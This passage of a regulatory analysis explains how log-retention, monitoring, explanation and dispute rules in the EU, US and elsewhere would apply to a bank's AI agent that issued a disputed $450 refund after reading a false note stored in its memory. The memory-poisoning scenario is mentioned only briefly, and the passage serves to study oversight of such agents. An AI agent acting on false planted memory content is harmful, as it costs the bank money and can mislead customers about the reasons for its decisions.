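Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly those on personal data, can change this period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial regulation already requires, which may mean keeping them for longer.

The six-month minimum for keeping records of what the system did would have been long enough for the refund. But if the agent had first used the February note in September, the bank could lawfully have deleted the record of run 3071 by then. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, twenty times the minimum for those records.

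A company has to keep only the logs it controls. If a bank rents an agent and the vendor stores the logs, the vendor must keep them, and the bank would need a contract that gives it access.

#### Monitoring and explanations

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, some of it from the companies that use the system. Where relevant, the analysis includes how the system interacts with other AI systems, which would cover an agent that relies on verdicts from a fraud-checking agent. The aim is to check that the system still complies with the Act. A provider could do that with statistics, so monitoring alone wouldn't guarantee an explanation of any one decision.

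Article 86 gives people affected by some high-risk decisions a right to an explanation. A customer whom the bank refused credit could ask about the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. If the refusal depended on a false note, the bank would need the run record to answer accurately. The Act does not explicitly link this right to run records, but the right gives banks a good reason to log what their agents read.

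#### Dates

These duties are not yet in force for high-risk systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment and credit assessment. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. Once the rules apply, a company that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

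Systems already in use may remain exempt for longer, because the rules generally apply to a high-risk system launched before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that launched a credit agent in November 2027 could argue that the agent's growing memory is not a change of design. If that argument succeeded, the bank would not have to keep logs at all, even though accumulated memory is one of the main reasons for wanting them.

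### Existing duties in individual disputes

Banks also have older duties that apply whether a person or an agent handles the case. Morrison Foerster notes that AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, but can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a breach. Under Regulation Z in the US, a bank generally has to settle a disputed credit card charge within two billing cycles, and at most 90 days. If it rejects the customer's claim, it has to explain why. It must also keep evidence of its compliance for two years.

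These rules protect customers, so they are of little help with the $450 refund, where the bank lost the money. But if a false note had led the agent to reject a good claim, the bank would owe the customer its reasons, and without the run record it might give reasons unrelated to what happened. Of the US rules described here, this old one gives a bank the strongest legal reason to know why its agent decided a particular case.

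### What each instrument would require for the refund

| Instrument | Mainly about | What it would require for the disputed run | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | Models | Nothing, because agents are out of scope | No |
| OCC Bulletin 2026-54 | Systems | Nothing; examiners may ask about controls, monitoring and records | No |
| State examiners' playbook | Systems | No set run record; examiners may ask questions and request documents | No; a guide for examiners |
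| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Models | Review and monitoring of the agent; no specified run record | A supervisor's expectation from May 2027 |
| UK's SS1/23 | Models | Independent validation if the agent counts as a model; no specified run record | A supervisor's expectation, for some banks |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Systems and events | Nothing for the agent as it stands; if it also assessed credit, technical documentation and logs kept for at least six months | Yes, from December 2027 |
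| Singapore's framework | Systems | Limits on tools, human approval of important actions, tests and monitoring | No |
| US memo M-26-04 | Models | Nothing from a private bank; a model, system or data card if a federal agency bought the model | Yes, for federal agencies |
| US Regulation Z | Individual disputes | Evidence that the bank followed the dispute rules, kept for two years; reasons if it had rejected the claim | Yes, for credit cards |
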